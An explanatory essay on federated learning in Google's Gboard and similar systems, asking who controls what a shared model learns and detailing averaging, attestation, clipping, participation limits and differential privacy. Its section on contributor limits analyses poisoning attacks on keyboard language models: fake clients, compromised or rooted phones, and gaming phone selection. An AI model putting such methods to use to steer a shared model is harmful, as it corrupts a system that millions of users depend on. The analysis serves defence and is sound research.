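# Federated learning as a precedent for sharing control over what an AI model learns

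## What it means to share control over a model's learning

Federated learning is a way of training one machine-learning model on data held by many separate devices or organisations. In its original form, each participant uses its own data to calculate a change to the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how the model responds to an input, and sends that change to a central server. The server averages the changes and applies the result to the shared model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). McMahan and Ramage announced in *Federated Learning* (2017) that Google was testing it in Gboard, its keyboard for Android phones. *Applied Federated Learning* (2018) reports that Gboard had over a billion installs.

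When the typing of millions of people changes one keyboard model, who decides what it learns? The typists have some claim, since the model would learn nothing new without them. But engineers choose what the model should predict and which version reaches the public. The averaging method also matters, because averaging the same contributions differently would produce a different model. McMahan and Ramage call the averaged result a "consensus change" to the shared model, which is generous, since no typist sees the change or agrees to it, and a person whose typing would have moved the model in the opposite direction gets the same new model as everyone else.

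### Five powers

Write authority is the power to change what a shared model learns. In federated learning, a client is a device or organisation that contributes to training. An update is the change to the model's parameters that a client computes from its own data. The operator is the organisation that runs the server, sets the training task and releases the model.

Write authority divides into five powers, each with an example from a phone keyboard. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019) describes Google's production system for phones, and *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (Zhang, Ramage and colleagues, 2023) describes how the keyboard uses it. The example of undoing comes from the usual life cycle of such models, which *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) describes step by step.

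| Power | What its holder can do | Keyboard example |
|---|---|---|
| Propose | Put forward a change to the model | A phone computes an update from its owner's typing and sends it to the server |
| Admit | Decide whose updates count | The server picks a few hundred phones from the many that report ready |
| Combine | Set the rule that turns many updates into one | The server averages the updates |
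| Release | Put the changed model into use | Google evaluates the trained model and rolls it out to Gboard's users |
| Undo | Withdraw a change | The operator halts a staged rollout and returns to the previous model |

One of these powers may have little effect without the others. A phone with a lot to contribute changes nothing if the server does not select it that night. The power to propose is also narrower than it sounds, because the phone's owner does not draft the update. The phone computes it by running a program that the server sent.

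Avent and colleagues consider fully decentralised learning, in which clients exchange models directly with their neighbours instead of going through a server. Someone must still choose the model, the algorithm and its settings, and someone must find the fault when training goes wrong. They suggest that a central authority could keep making those decisions, or that the client who proposes the task could make them, or the participants could do so through a consensus scheme.

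### One round of training

A round is one cycle of contributing and combining, and the cohort is the set of clients that take part in it. In the system that Bonawitz and colleagues describe, phones signal the server that they are ready when they are idle, charging and on an unmetered network such as wifi. Tens of thousands may do so around the same time. The server selects a cohort from these, typically a few hundred phones, and sends each one the current model and a plan, which contains the training program and instructions on which stored examples to use and how many times to go through them.

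Each phone then trains its copy of the model on its own data. If the model predicts the next word, the program compares each prediction with the word the person actually typed and adjusts each parameter slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over small batches of examples, a procedure called stochastic gradient descent. The phone then sends back its update, the difference between its trained copy and the model it received.

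The server waits until enough phones have reported, ignores any that report later, averages the updates and applies the average to the shared model. The next round starts from the updated model. If too few phones report in time, the server abandons the round and leaves the model unchanged. On average, between 6% and 10% of phones drop out, so the server usually selects 130% of its target number.

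Bonawitz and colleagues describe training one Gboard model, a next-word predictor with about 1.4 million parameters. Training took 3,000 rounds over five days and used 600 million sentences from 1.5 million users. That is an average of 400 sentences per user and, if nobody took part twice, 500 users per round. The finished model's top suggestion was correct 16.4% of the time, against 13.0% for an older model based on counts of short word sequences. Phones used the half-trained versions only for training, and engineers compared the finished model with its predecessors in live experiments.

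### The averaging rule

The combining step in this system is federated averaging, which McMahan and colleagues introduced. In terms of updates, the rule is

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,\Delta_k$$

Here $w_t$ is the shared model before the round and $w_{t+1}$ the model after it. $\Delta_k$ is the update from client $k$, $n_k$ is the number of training examples on that client, and $n$ is the total number of examples across the cohort. (The original paper averages the clients' trained models instead of their updates. The two come to the same thing, because every client starts from $w_t$ and the weights add up to one.)

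Take a cohort of three clients and look at a single parameter. Client A has 10 examples and sends +0.4, client B has 30 and sends −0.2, and client C has 60 and sends +0.1. There are 100 examples in all, so the weights are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6:

$$0.1 \times 0.4 \;+\; 0.3 \times (-0.2) \;+\; 0.6 \times 0.1 \;=\; 0.04 - 0.06 + 0.06 \;=\; +0.04$$

If the parameter was 1.00 before the round, it is now 1.04. Client A sent by far the largest change but had few training examples, so its change moved the total by only 0.04.

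A small change to the combining rule or to the membership of the cohort can give quite a different result, even when the updates from A and B stay the same. If every client had equal weight, regardless of its number of examples, the average would be +0.10. If client C's phone lost its connection and the server averaged the other two, the result would be (4 − 6)/40, or −0.05, and the parameter would move in the opposite direction.

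Federated averaging weights each client's update by its number of examples because training aims to reduce the average error over all examples, wherever they are. If every client takes part and takes exactly one step using all of its data, the weighted average equals the step that ordinary training would take on the pooled data. In this sense, federated averaging treats all examples equally, so someone who types a lot has more influence than someone who types little.

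In practice, clients take many steps before they report, because communication is slow and computing on the phone takes little time by comparison. McMahan and colleagues found that this cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100. But the result then no longer exactly matches pooled training, and averaging could in principle produce a very bad model. They showed this risk with pairs of small networks that recognise handwritten digits, training each network on its own 600 examples. The average performed badly when the two networks began from different random parameters, but when they began from the same parameters, it had a lower error on the full training set than either network alone. Every federated round starts from the same parameters, because the server sends the whole cohort the same model.

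All of this assumes that the server follows the rule. McMahan and colleagues acknowledged from the start that clients must still place "some trust" in it.

### Phones and organisations as clients

The word "client" covers very different participants. Avent and colleagues call a system cross-device when its clients are phones or other consumer devices, and they put the typical number at between a million and ten billion. They call it cross-silo when the clients are organisations, typically between 2 and 100. These might be hospitals or financial firms that want a joint model, but legal or confidentiality constraints prevent them from pooling their records.

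The two settings differ in more than the number of participants. The server can address a hospital in a consortium by name. The hospital is almost always online, and it can take part in every round and carry information from one round to the next. The server in a cross-device system has no list of named phones, so it uses whichever devices are available, and each will probably take part only once in the training of a given model.

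Each participant's influence also differs between the two scales. If five hospitals hold equal numbers of records, each contributes a fifth of every average, and any one of them could make a noticeable difference by leaving. A phone in a cohort of 500 contributes about 1/500 of an average and then probably doesn't take part again. Its owner can withdraw without anyone noticing, which makes refusal easy but gives the owner no bargaining power.

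### Two definitions of federated learning

The meaning of "federated" has changed. In 2019, Avent and colleagues proposed a definition in which several clients solve a machine-learning problem together, coordinated by a central server. Each client's raw data must be "stored locally and not exchanged or transferred". Clients send only focused updates, which contain the minimum information needed for the task, and the server is meant to aggregate them immediately.

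*Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) replaced that definition. All six researchers worked at Google, and two of them, Peter Kairouz and Brendan McMahan, had conceived and edited the 2019 paper it came from. The new definition keeps the clients and the coordinating provider but drops the condition about where raw data must stay. Instead, a complete system should give clients full control over their data, over "the set of workloads allowed to access their data", and over how far those workloads anonymise what they produce. A workload is a program that processes the data, such as a training run.

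Under the 2024 wording, federated learning can compute updates on the operator's machines instead of the phone. Suppose a phone encrypts its owner's recent typing and uploads it to a data centre, where a training program decrypts it inside sealed hardware. This is not federated learning under the 2019 wording, however strong the encryption, because raw data has left the client. It can be under the 2024 wording, if the phone approved the program beforehand and no other program can read the upload. The new wording also allows users to let a third party they trust choose the permitted workloads.

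Daly and colleagues wanted this for engineering reasons. They estimated that phones could in practice train models with up to roughly 10 to 20 million parameters, while large language models have billions. They also wanted outsiders to be able to verify what the server does, which earlier systems hardly allowed.

The 2024 test is harder to apply, however, than the 2019 test, which one could apply by asking whether raw data had left the device. The 2024 test depends on how good the controls are, and its proposers concede that the label "federated" does not by itself establish what privacy a system provides. The word "clients" is also ambiguous. On a phone, the client is software that the operator may well have written, so control by the client is not necessarily control by the person holding the phone.

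Both definitions leave most questions about write authority open. They regulate who may see data or run programs on it. A system could satisfy either one while the operator alone decides whom to admit, how to combine the updates and when to release the result. The newer definition is already being put into practice. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gboard now trains models on encrypted uploads, each tied to a published list of permitted programs.

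### Assistants that keep learning

A continually learning assistant is an AI assistant whose users keep changing its shared behaviour after release by using it. Chat assistants have not normally worked this way. Telling a model that it did a good job does not alter its weights (parameters), as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explained in January 2026. Developers have adjusted the weights in large batches before release.

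Some writers use "continual learning" only for changes to a model's weights. The essay *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* defines it that way, and also sets out the case that such changes may prove unnecessary if a model can hold months of work in its context, the text it can take in at one time. Shared behaviour can also change through memory stored outside the model. *RADE* (2026), a proposed framework for running language-model systems safely, separates this memory, where someone can correct or delete an item without retraining, from rarer updates to the weights. Unlike a note that an assistant keeps about one user for that user alone, a memory that a whole company's staff use changes shared behaviour even if the weights stay the same.

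Updating the weights from live use is already a commercial practice. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, said in March 2026 that it trains its Composer model on users' interactions and produces a new version every five hours. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) presents a similar cycle as a research method, in which the model works in the users' environment, a server trains it on records of that work, and the improved model goes back to the users.

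These assistant systems follow a loop similar to a round of federated learning. A central party sends out a shared model, collects traces of what people did with it, and uses them to make the next version for everyone. In the original keyboard system, the phone does the training and returns an update, whereas in these assistant systems the user's side supplies the experience and the server does the training.

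## Mapping who decides what in a phone keyboard

Working out who holds write authority in a real system mostly means listing every decision that shapes the released model, in the order the decisions come up, and naming who makes each one. Many of these decisions are automated, and those belong to whoever wrote the rule and can rewrite it. A column for anyone who could refuse or overrule a decision is also useful, because descriptions of a system tend to cover what normally happens and leave out who could have stopped it.

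The table below shows who decided what in Gboard when phones computed their own updates. Most entries come from Bonawitz and colleagues and from the white paper by Zhang and colleagues.

| Decision | Power | Who makes it | Who or what can limit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to train, and on which stored data | Propose | Gboard's engineers | Code reviewers and automatic tests |
| Whether a new use of people's data is acceptable | Admit | Privacy reviewers inside Google | Google's own policies |
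| When a phone may take part | Admit | Engineers, whose conditions the phone's software checks | The owner, who can switch training off |
| Which ready phones join a round | Admit | Engineers, whose settings the server applies | Phones that drop out |
| How many updates become one change | Combine | Engineers choose the rule and a separate team runs the service | Code reviewers, who enforce minimum group sizes |
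| Who may open half-trained models | Informs release | Google, through access lists | Google's own policies |
| When to stop, what to test and what to ship | Release | Gboard's engineers | Results of live tests |
| Whether to withdraw a shipped model | Undo | Google, which controls the rollout | Nobody outside Google |

### From the task to the average

Gboard's engineers write the training task and fix the model's vocabulary before any phone is involved. The task includes the criteria for picking examples from a phone's store of recent typing. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes tasks defined by feature, language and country, such as next-word prediction for people who type English in the United States. The vocabulary for next-word prediction has roughly 10,000 to 20,000 words. Typists then change how likely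 the model is to suggest each of those words, but the model cannot predict a word outside the vocabulary, however often people type it.

Engineers also decide what counts as success. *Applied Federated Learning* describes a model that filters Gboard's search suggestions. The engineers recorded whether each person clicked a suggestion or ignored it, so a person who ignored a restaurant link because she had already booked a table counted the same as one who found the link useless. After training, they chose a threshold, the score a suggestion needed before anyone saw it. In live use, the same trained model kept 67% of the suggestions people would otherwise have seen at one threshold and 24% at a stricter one, a difference due entirely to the engineers' choice.

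Google had less control over the data. It meant to train this model on phones in the United States and Canada, but selected them by language setting, and many phones in India come with American English as the default. Indian phones therefore did much of the training during the North American day. Google corrected this in later versions of the system.

The server accepts a task only if it is built from peer-reviewed code, passes its own tests in simulation, stays within expected limits on memory and other resources, and runs on every version of the training software it is meant to support. These checks protect phones from faulty programs but don't address what the keyboard should learn.

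Zhang and colleagues say every new use of federated learning in Gboard must go through a separate privacy review. In 2023 Google also began requiring differential privacy for all new Gboard language models. Differential privacy guarantees that one person's data barely changes the distribution of possible results, which limits what a model can retain about an individual. Google both set this requirement and enforces it.

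The training software runs only while a phone meets conditions that engineers set for charging, idleness and network connection. Bonawitz and colleagues mention that the operator once discovered from its logs that training was "happening when it shouldn't have". An owner asleep while the phone charged would have had little chance of noticing.

The server then picks the cohort at random. Each task comes with a plan that has one part for the phone and another for the server, and the server's part contains the instructions for combining the updates. The engineers who choose the objective therefore also choose the combining rule, within what the reviewers allow.

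### Separate duties inside Google

According to Zhang and colleagues, a service team separate from Gboard operates Google's federated learning system, so the engineers who write the task do not run the aggregation. The service does not log individual updates or give anyone access to them, and it discards connection details such as the phone's network address before aggregation. Access lists restrict who can reach the system, and multi-party authorisation prevents any employee from carrying out a sensitive action alone. Code reviewers look for mistakes and enforce a minimum number of updates in each aggregate. For some models, Google adds secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that lets the server learn the sum of the updates but no individual update.

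Access to the model widens once a round closes. The system saves the averaged model to storage the engineers chose, and people on the access list for that use can open it. They need some access to tell whether training is working. After release, far more people can access the model because every user's phone has a copy. Zhang and colleagues therefore apply their strongest anonymisation to the models that go back to users.

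Banks separate duties in a similar way by having one clerk request a payment and another approve it. Gboard's arrangement makes it hard for one curious or careless employee to read what somebody's phone sent, but it does much less to limit write authority. The service team can keep an engineer from accessing individual updates, but the white paper describes no role for that team in deciding whether the keyboard should offer longer phrases or how readily it should correct spelling.

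All of these people also work for Google. If the company decided to relax one of its rules, a separate internal team might object, but it could not hold out as an independent organisation could. Phone owners would not have known, because they could not verify what ran on the server, as Daly and colleagues acknowledged in 2026.

### What the person typing controls

Google turns federated learning on by default in Gboard. Users can turn it off "at any time" in the keyboard's privacy settings, according to Google's help page *Learn how Gboard gets better* (as of June 2026). The "Improve for everyone" option covers the shared model, while "Personalize for you" improves recognition for that user only. A delete command clears the words and other data that Gboard has saved on the phone.

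Gboard may ask people who dictate to donate short recordings, which Google collects only from those who agree. Refusing does not turn off federated learning, which is on by default. There is a case for treating the two differently, since a donated recording leaves the phone and a human reviewer may listen to it. But the default means that many contributors to the shared model have probably never decided whether to contribute.

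Google tells users on its help page that federated learning does not send Google the text they type, only what the technology learns from it. That describes on-device training well, but it fits Google's newer system awkwardly, because phones in that system upload the training data itself in encrypted form.

Owners could also inspect the software on their own phones to check whether it applied protections such as secure aggregation as claimed, though Daly and colleagues say this would take "substantial effort". They noted in 2024 that some federated learning software, such as Android's Private Compute Core, had public source code, while other systems remained proprietary. Even when the code is public, it is difficult to confirm that a phone is running it.

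The same 2024 paper sets two goals for future systems, both of which go beyond what Gboard's switch offers. People should be able to read a plain summary of any computation that used their data, and to choose among individual training tasks. Gboard's switch covers every task at once, so a user cannot decline to help with search suggestions while still helping with autocorrection. She also doesn't choose the objective or vote on a release.

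She also cannot see what her own typing changed. Google could perhaps show her the update her phone sent, but showing how it affected the released model would be harder. The server averages each update with hundreds or thousands of others and then discards it. Differential privacy also works by making one person's effect hard to detect, so stronger protection leaves less to show her.

### The release gate

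Users get a model only after training ends, and the engineers decide when that is. Xu and colleagues describe a model for Spain that was good enough at next-word prediction after 1,240 rounds of training. The team continued to 1,900 because Smart Compose, a feature that offers longer completions, uses the same model and was still improving. Compared with the earlier model, the new one triggered Smart Compose 4.23% more often at round 1,240 and 9.51% more often at round 1,900. Extra rounds weaken the privacy guarantee if the other settings stay the same, so the engineers traded some privacy for a more useful keyboard.

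Once training stops, the engineers may compress the model to suit phones. They then evaluate it and run a live A/B test, in which some users receive the new model while others keep the old one. For Gboard, they compare measures such as how often people pick the suggestions, how fast they type and how often they have to change a word. If the results are good enough, Google rolls the model out.

Live tests matter because measurements taken during training can be misleading. At one threshold, the search-suggestion filter in *Applied Federated Learning* was expected to keep 89% of clicks, based on its training results, but it kept only 77% in live use. The researchers suspected that the training phones were unrepresentative. Those phones had to meet the charging and network conditions and have at least 2 GB of memory, while the released model went to phones of every kind.

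Bonawitz and colleagues expected their A/B tests to reveal any model that uneven participation had made worse, and they had not seen a problem in practice. But an A/B test compares averages over large groups, so a model that served most people slightly better and a small group much worse could still pass unless the engineers looked at that group separately.

Google also decides whether a model's test results are good enough to launch it. When Xu and colleagues trained a US English model with both differential privacy and secure aggregation, people picked its suggestions 0.30% less often than those of the existing model, which had no differential privacy. Google launched it anyway. Accepting that drop in exchange for the privacy guarantee was probably sensible, but Google made the choice on its users' behalf.

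Google also decides where to release a model. Xu and Zhang (2024), in *Advances in private training for production on-device language models*, report that Google trained a Spanish model on phones across several Latin American countries and launched it in Colombia, Ecuador, Guatemala, Mexico and Venezuela. If phones in other countries took part in the training, their owners helped build a model they did not receive in that launch.

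Because of this sequence, the shared model that people type with changes only with each release. A training run takes weeks. Xu and Zhang describe a Portuguese model for Brazil that trained for 2,000 rounds over 14 days, with no phone contributing more than twice. An English run on the older system lasted 85 days, according to Daly and colleagues. A phrase that someone types on Monday may enter a round that night, but it cannot change anyone's suggestions through the shared model until the run ends, the tests finish and the new version ships.

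The delay lets engineers compare one fixed model with another in a live test and ship the model they tested. If the model changed every hour, the results of a two-week test would describe a model that no longer existed. Google kept live testing when it changed systems. Daly and colleagues ran an A/B test of an English model from the newer system, with 3.5 million phones in each group.

### The same decisions at Apple and Meta

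Apple's system lets phone owners see somewhat more than Google's does. *Federated Evaluation and Tuning for On-Device Personalization* (Paulik, Seigel and colleagues, 2021) compares the two. Only phones opted into Apple's data collection programme take part, and when an owner opts out, the phone erases its store of training data. Owners can use the privacy settings to look up what their phone has sent. Each phone downloads a list of tasks and draws one at random, but Apple sets the odds and so controls roughly how many phones attempt each task. Apple temporarily stores individual updates, encrypted and with noise added, whereas Google's server combines them in memory and stores only the aggregate. The teams behind individual apps write the tasks and commonly run A/B tests before a full release.

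Apple also uses the system for tuning, where the server learns a few settings and the phones only report how well different values work. In one run, the team tuning news recommendations in the Stocks app counted an article as a success if the reader tapped its headline. In another, the reader had to stay in the article for a set number of seconds. In live tests, the first version raised daily article views by 1.98% with no significant change in time spent, and the second raised views by 1.87% and time spent by 0.90%. The data came from readers' behaviour in both runs, but Apple's team decided which behaviour counted as a success.

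Meta's Papaya system differs mainly in how it admits and combines updates. According to Daly and colleagues, phones compute and upload their updates independently instead of in a synchronised cohort, and the server weights each update as it adds it to the model. A slow phone's update is therefore less likely to be left out, but the operator must also decide how to weight updates. Papaya combines them inside a trusted execution environment, a hardware-protected area of a processor that hides its data from the machine's owner.

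### Shared authority or central authority?

The Gboard table could mean either that the typists and Google share authority over the model, or that Google holds the authority and the phones supply distributed labour.

There is more evidence for the first reading than the table shows. Bonawitz and colleagues describe phones as "fully self-controlled actors" that join and leave rounds at will, and the server abandons any round in which too few phones report back. Typists also supply content that the engineers did not have. *Federated Learning Of Out-Of-Vocabulary Words* (2019) describes a Gboard model that learned from people's typing to spell out words missing from the keyboard's vocabulary. When the researchers sampled words from the model, they found some that were trending in the news. Engineers fix the vocabulary for each model, but they can draw on words people type without having to think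 of them first. A model is also unlikely to ship if people ignore its suggestions in live tests.

The best evidence for the second reading comes from cases where the engineers changed a decision while the typists' behaviour stayed the same. With the search-suggestion filter, a new threshold cut the share of suggestions people saw from 67% to 24%. In Spain, the engineers continued training for another 660 rounds to serve a second feature. Typists affect the live tests, but the engineers choose the measures and decide how much of a loss to accept, as they did with the US English model.

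The second reading fits better, although "labour" is not quite the right word, since the phone does the computing and its owner wrote her messages for her own reasons. Users' typing supplies much of what the model learns, while Google decides what to use that material for and whether the result reaches anyone, though users do have a right to leave.

Training could continue even if many people used that right together. Xu and colleagues estimated that about 830,000 phones were available to train the next-word model for Portugal, and each round needed 6,500 of them, less than 1%. If half the owners switched off in protest, the server could still fill its rounds, but it would have to call on each remaining phone about twice as often, at best every 64 rounds instead of every 128. More frequent participation would weaken the privacy guarantee for the people who stayed. Google might also have to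 add more noise and accept a worse model to meet its own privacy target.

So a mass withdrawal could make the model worse, but it could not steer the model towards something the typists would prefer. To do that, they would have to coordinate what they type. Bonawitz and colleagues consider content farms that use genuine phones to steer a model, and they list this as a kind of manipulation.

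## Deciding who may contribute and how much each may change

When a server averages updates from thousands of phones, one person can gain influence over the model by controlling more phones or by sending larger updates, so an operator needs to limit both. Google checks which devices may join its keyboard training, caps the size of each admitted phone's updates and how often it takes part, and adds random noise. Google introduced the caps and the noise mainly to protect privacy, and they are less effective at limiting influence.

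### Checking for genuine phones

Phones take part in federated learning anonymously, so the server uses attestation instead of a login to check that each request comes from a genuine device running the genuine app. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, each phone sends the server a token with its request. To verify the client, the server passes the token to another Google service, similar to the one Android developers use to detect tampered apps. The token contains no device identifier, and the server discards it before aggregation.

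Without this check, a single computer could pose as a million phones, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. Every admitted client counts towards the average, so an attacker with enough fake clients could outvote the real ones. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021), a study of attacks on production systems co-written by two Google researchers, assumes that the operator has already solved this problem. It argues that a company facing millions of fake accounts should improve its attestation before it deploys federated learning.

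Bonawitz and colleagues claim only that attestation gives "some protection" against poisoned data. This modest claim is right, because attestation checks the device and the app but not the person typing. A genuine phone would pass even if its owner typed nonsense all day, and so would a thousand genuine phones owned by one person. The server could not easily tell that those phones had one owner, because the token that keeps ordinary users anonymous would keep this owner anonymous too.

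### The price of a thousand phones

Suppose that 10 million phones are available to train a keyboard model and that 0.01% of them, or 1,000, are compromised, meaning that an attacker controls their data or their updates. If the server picks 6,500 phones at random for each round, the average number of compromised phones in a cohort is

$$6{,}500 \times 0.0001 = 0.65$$

The chance that a cohort contains no compromised phones is $0.9999^{6500}$, or about 52%, so at least one takes part in about 48% of rounds. Over 2,000 rounds, the attacker would contribute about 1,300 updates.

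Shejwalkar and colleagues estimate that a phone costs about $25, so a thousand would cost about $25,000. An attacker who wants to write the updates directly, instead of typing misleading text, must also root each phone, or take full control of its operating system. He must then avoid antimalware tools and Android's abuse checks, and probably pay engineers to keep his code working as the app changes. He could instead rent an existing network of hijacked phones or hide code in a popular app. But anyone with that much access to other people's phones could make more money by stealing passwords or committing advertising fraud than by corrupting a keyboard model.

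For these reasons, Shejwalkar and colleagues consider 0.01% of clients a realistic ceiling for attackers who manipulate updates directly, and 0.1% for those who only feed false data to the normal training program. Earlier research on attacks that aim to lower a model's overall accuracy typically assumed that 20% to 50% of clients were compromised. For Gboard, which has about a billion installs, 25% would mean 250 million phones.

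The argument is convincing for criminals who want money, but less so for a government or a rival company, since $25,000 is a small sum to either. The same study mentions that competitors might gain from making a service slightly worse. The two ceilings come from earlier surveys and discussions among experts, and nobody has measured how many phones in a production system are compromised. The sums would be even smaller for a service that an attacker could join with an account and no hardware.

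The example also assumes that the server picks the attacker's phones no more often than anyone else's. In 2026 Daly and colleagues reported that Google's older system was more likely to select phones that were available often or at unpopular times. An attacker could leave a thousand phones charging on wifi all day so that they were selected more often than other people's.

### Whose typing reaches the model

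This selection bias affects ordinary typists too. Daly and colleagues compared two ways of training a Japanese keyboard model. In the older system, where phones computed their own updates, only 8.5 million (24%) of the 35.5 million phones available at some point during the 38 days of training contributed. Another 20.5 million never received a training task. The remaining 6.5 million received at least one task but never finished one, for instance because the phone stopped meeting the conditions for taking part.

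For the newer system, which trains on encrypted uploads, Google collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used all of them. A phone does much less work to prepare an upload than to train a model, so interruptions were rare. Most of the available phones that did not upload had no suitable data.

The newer system included about twice as many contributors as the older one and spread influence more evenly among them. Each run had 3,000 rounds of 6,500 places, or 19.5 million places in all. In the older system, the phones that contributed filled an average of 2.3 places each, while 27 million available phones filled none. In the newer one, the server used each upload about 1.1 times on average. Coverage did not necessarily rise from 24% to 50%, however, because the 35.5 million phones became available over 38 days and the uploads arrived in six.

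Daly and colleagues do not say who owned the phones that were left out. People with slow phones or no wifi at home probably contributed less than others, and there is no reason to expect them to type like everyone else. The newer system reduces this bias without removing it. A phone must still be charging and on wifi to upload, and one that meets those conditions only once a week could miss a six-day collection period. Google could collect for longer, but the keys that decrypt the uploads expire. If they last 30 days, every extra day of collection leaves one less day for training.

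Google's engineers chose the charging and wifi conditions to save people's batteries and data allowances, but these conditions also affect whose language the keyboard learns.

### Limiting the size of an update

If updates could be any size, admission checks would achieve little. One phone in a cohort of 6,500 could move the average as far as it liked by sending an update 6,500 times that large. Clipping prevents this by scaling an update down so that its length does not exceed a fixed bound, $C$. The length of an update, written $\|\Delta\|$, is the square root of the sum of the squares of all its parameter changes. The clipped update is

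$$\Delta' = \Delta \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{C}{\|\Delta\|}\right)$$

Xu and colleagues found a bound of 5 suitable for a British English model. With that bound, an update of length 3 would pass unchanged, while an update of length 20 would shrink to a quarter of its length and keep its direction.

In this version of the system the server gives every clipped update equal weight, whereas the original federated averaging gave more weight to clients with more examples. With $n$ clients, the average is

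$$\bar\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Delta'_i$$

If client $j$ had sent an update of all zeros, the average would differ by $\Delta'_j/n$. Clipping guarantees that $\Delta'_j$ is no longer than $C$, so one client can move the average by at most $C/n$. With $C = 5$ and $n = 6{,}500$, that is about 0.0008. (An attacker who replaces an honest update with a hostile one can change the average by up to $2C/n$, because the two updates might point in opposite directions.)

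This bound applies to the average, not directly to the finished model. The server multiplies the average by a learning rate and also uses momentum, which carries 90% of each round's movement into the next. The effects of one update can therefore add up over later rounds to ten times its effect in the first. Length is also an imperfect measure of influence, since a short update concentrated on a few parameters might change a particular suggestion more than a long one spread over millions.

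Engineers can let the system find a value for the bound $C$. Each phone reports whether its update was shorter than the current bound, and the server adjusts the bound until about half of them are. Clipping then shortens the other half, so it routinely affects ordinary updates as well as extreme ones. With this automatic method, a German model made no progress in its first 1,000 rounds. Xu and colleagues therefore used the method only in small trial runs to estimate a good bound, which they kept fixed during the final training.

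The phone clips its own update as part of the program the server sends, so an attacker who has rooted the phone could skip that step. A server that can see each update could clip it again, but secure aggregation hides individual updates from the server, so the $C/n$ limit must then be enforced some other way.

### Limiting how often a phone takes part

A phone that joined every round could move the average by $C/n$ each time, so Google makes phones wait between contributions. McMahan and Thakurta (2022), in *Federated Learning with Formal Differential Privacy Guarantees*, explain that each phone can keep a record of the models it has contributed to and skip later rounds. They describe Google's first production model with a formal privacy guarantee, a next-word predictor for Spanish. It trained for 2,000 rounds in six days, and each phone could take part at most once every 24 hours.

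Xu and colleagues later raised the wait for phones in Spain to 144 hours. The shortest gap between two contributions from the same phone rose from 313 to 526 rounds. The longest possible gap was about 647 rounds, because Spain had an estimated 4.21 million phones and each round used 6,500 of them.

An operator cannot lengthen the wait indefinitely, since training stops if too few phones are eligible. This constraint is tightest for small populations. In Portugal, with about 830,000 phones, a single phone could take part in up to 8 of the 530 rounds that produced the next-word model. In Brazil, with about 16.6 million phones, the limit was 3 rounds out of 3,600. As a share of all rounds, the most active phone in Portugal could take part 18 times as often as the most active one in Brazil. The Portuguese phone could therefore influence its model more, and its owner had less privacy.

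In this system, a timer on each phone enforces the wait, because the server does not recognise returning phones. Xu and colleagues accordingly say that their privacy guarantee covers "well-behaved clients", meaning those that follow the algorithm and its participation limits. The design is sensible for privacy, because a phone that breaks these rules does not weaken the guarantee for anyone else, and one that ignores the timer mostly puts its own owner's data at risk. But the timer is a weak limit on write authority, since the attackers it should restrain are the people most likely to disable it, and only attestation would stop them. In the newer system, the training program on the server schedules uploads, which cut the maximum participation for one English model from eight rounds to three.

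### Adding noise

With clipping and a participation cap in place, the operator knows the most that one phone can contribute. Differential privacy also requires random noise, to hide whether that phone contributed at all. Google uses an algorithm called DP-FTRL, short for "differentially private follow-the-regularised-leader". McMahan, Xu and Zhang (2024), in *A Hassle-free Algorithm for Private Learning in Practice*, set it out in full. A round goes like this:

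1. The server sends the current model to a cohort of phones that have not taken part recently.
2. Each phone trains the model on its own data and clips its update to length $C$.
3. The server adds the clipped updates together.
4. It adds fresh random noise to the sum and subtracts part of the noise from earlier rounds.
5. It divides the result by the cohort size and uses it to update the model.

The noise is large compared with any one phone's contribution. For the British English model, Xu and colleagues set the noise's standard deviation at seven times $C$, or 35, for each parameter. Divided by 6,500, that is about 0.005 per parameter, while a single phone can move the whole average by at most 0.0008. The model can still learn because when thousands of phones push in the same direction, the sum of their contributions stands out from the noise.

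For the same reason, an operator can improve privacy by enlarging the cohort. Xu and colleagues compared a cohort of 500 phones with one of 6,500, and increased the noise by the same factor of 13. The final models were about equally accurate, but each phone's contribution was much better hidden in the larger cohort. The drawback is that many more phones have to take part in the training.

Subtracting earlier noise looks as though it should undo the protection. It helps because the model depends on the running total of all the updates, so the noise left in that total matters more than the noise in any one round. Take two rounds and a phone that takes part in only one of them, and suppose that independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 in each round would give enough privacy. The total after two rounds then contains noise with a standard deviation of

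$$\sqrt{1^2 + 1^2} \approx 1.41$$

Now let the server subtract half of the first round's noise in the second round. An observer who sees both results gets a second clue about that noise, so the server has to make all of its noise larger, by a factor of $\sqrt{1 + 0.5^2} \approx 1.12$, to keep the same level of privacy. The total contains half of the first draw and all of the second, which comes to

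$$1.12 \times \sqrt{0.5^2 + 1^2} = 1.25$$

Each round is noisier than before, but the total is more accurate. Over thousands of rounds, the choice of what to subtract makes a considerable difference. McMahan and colleagues reported in 2024 that a better pattern of subtraction cut one production model's privacy budget by more than half, with every other setting unchanged.

An older method, DP-FedAvg, needed the server to choose phones uniformly at random to give a strong privacy guarantee. McMahan and Thakurta explain that this is hard to ensure when phones connect only while charging and on wifi. DP-FTRL doesn't need random selection, but it requires a known limit on how often each phone takes part.

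### What the privacy budget promises

Let $M$ be the training procedure, $D$ the contributions of all phones, and $D'$ the same contributions with everything from one phone replaced by zeros. Training satisfies $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible results,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

One phone's participation can make any result at most $e^\varepsilon$ times as likely as it would otherwise be, apart from a tiny allowance $\delta$. A smaller $\varepsilon$, also called the privacy budget, gives a stronger privacy guarantee. According to Xu and Zhang, Google had launched more than 30 Gboard language models by February 2024, with $\varepsilon$ between 0.994 and 13.69 and $\delta$ at one in ten billion.

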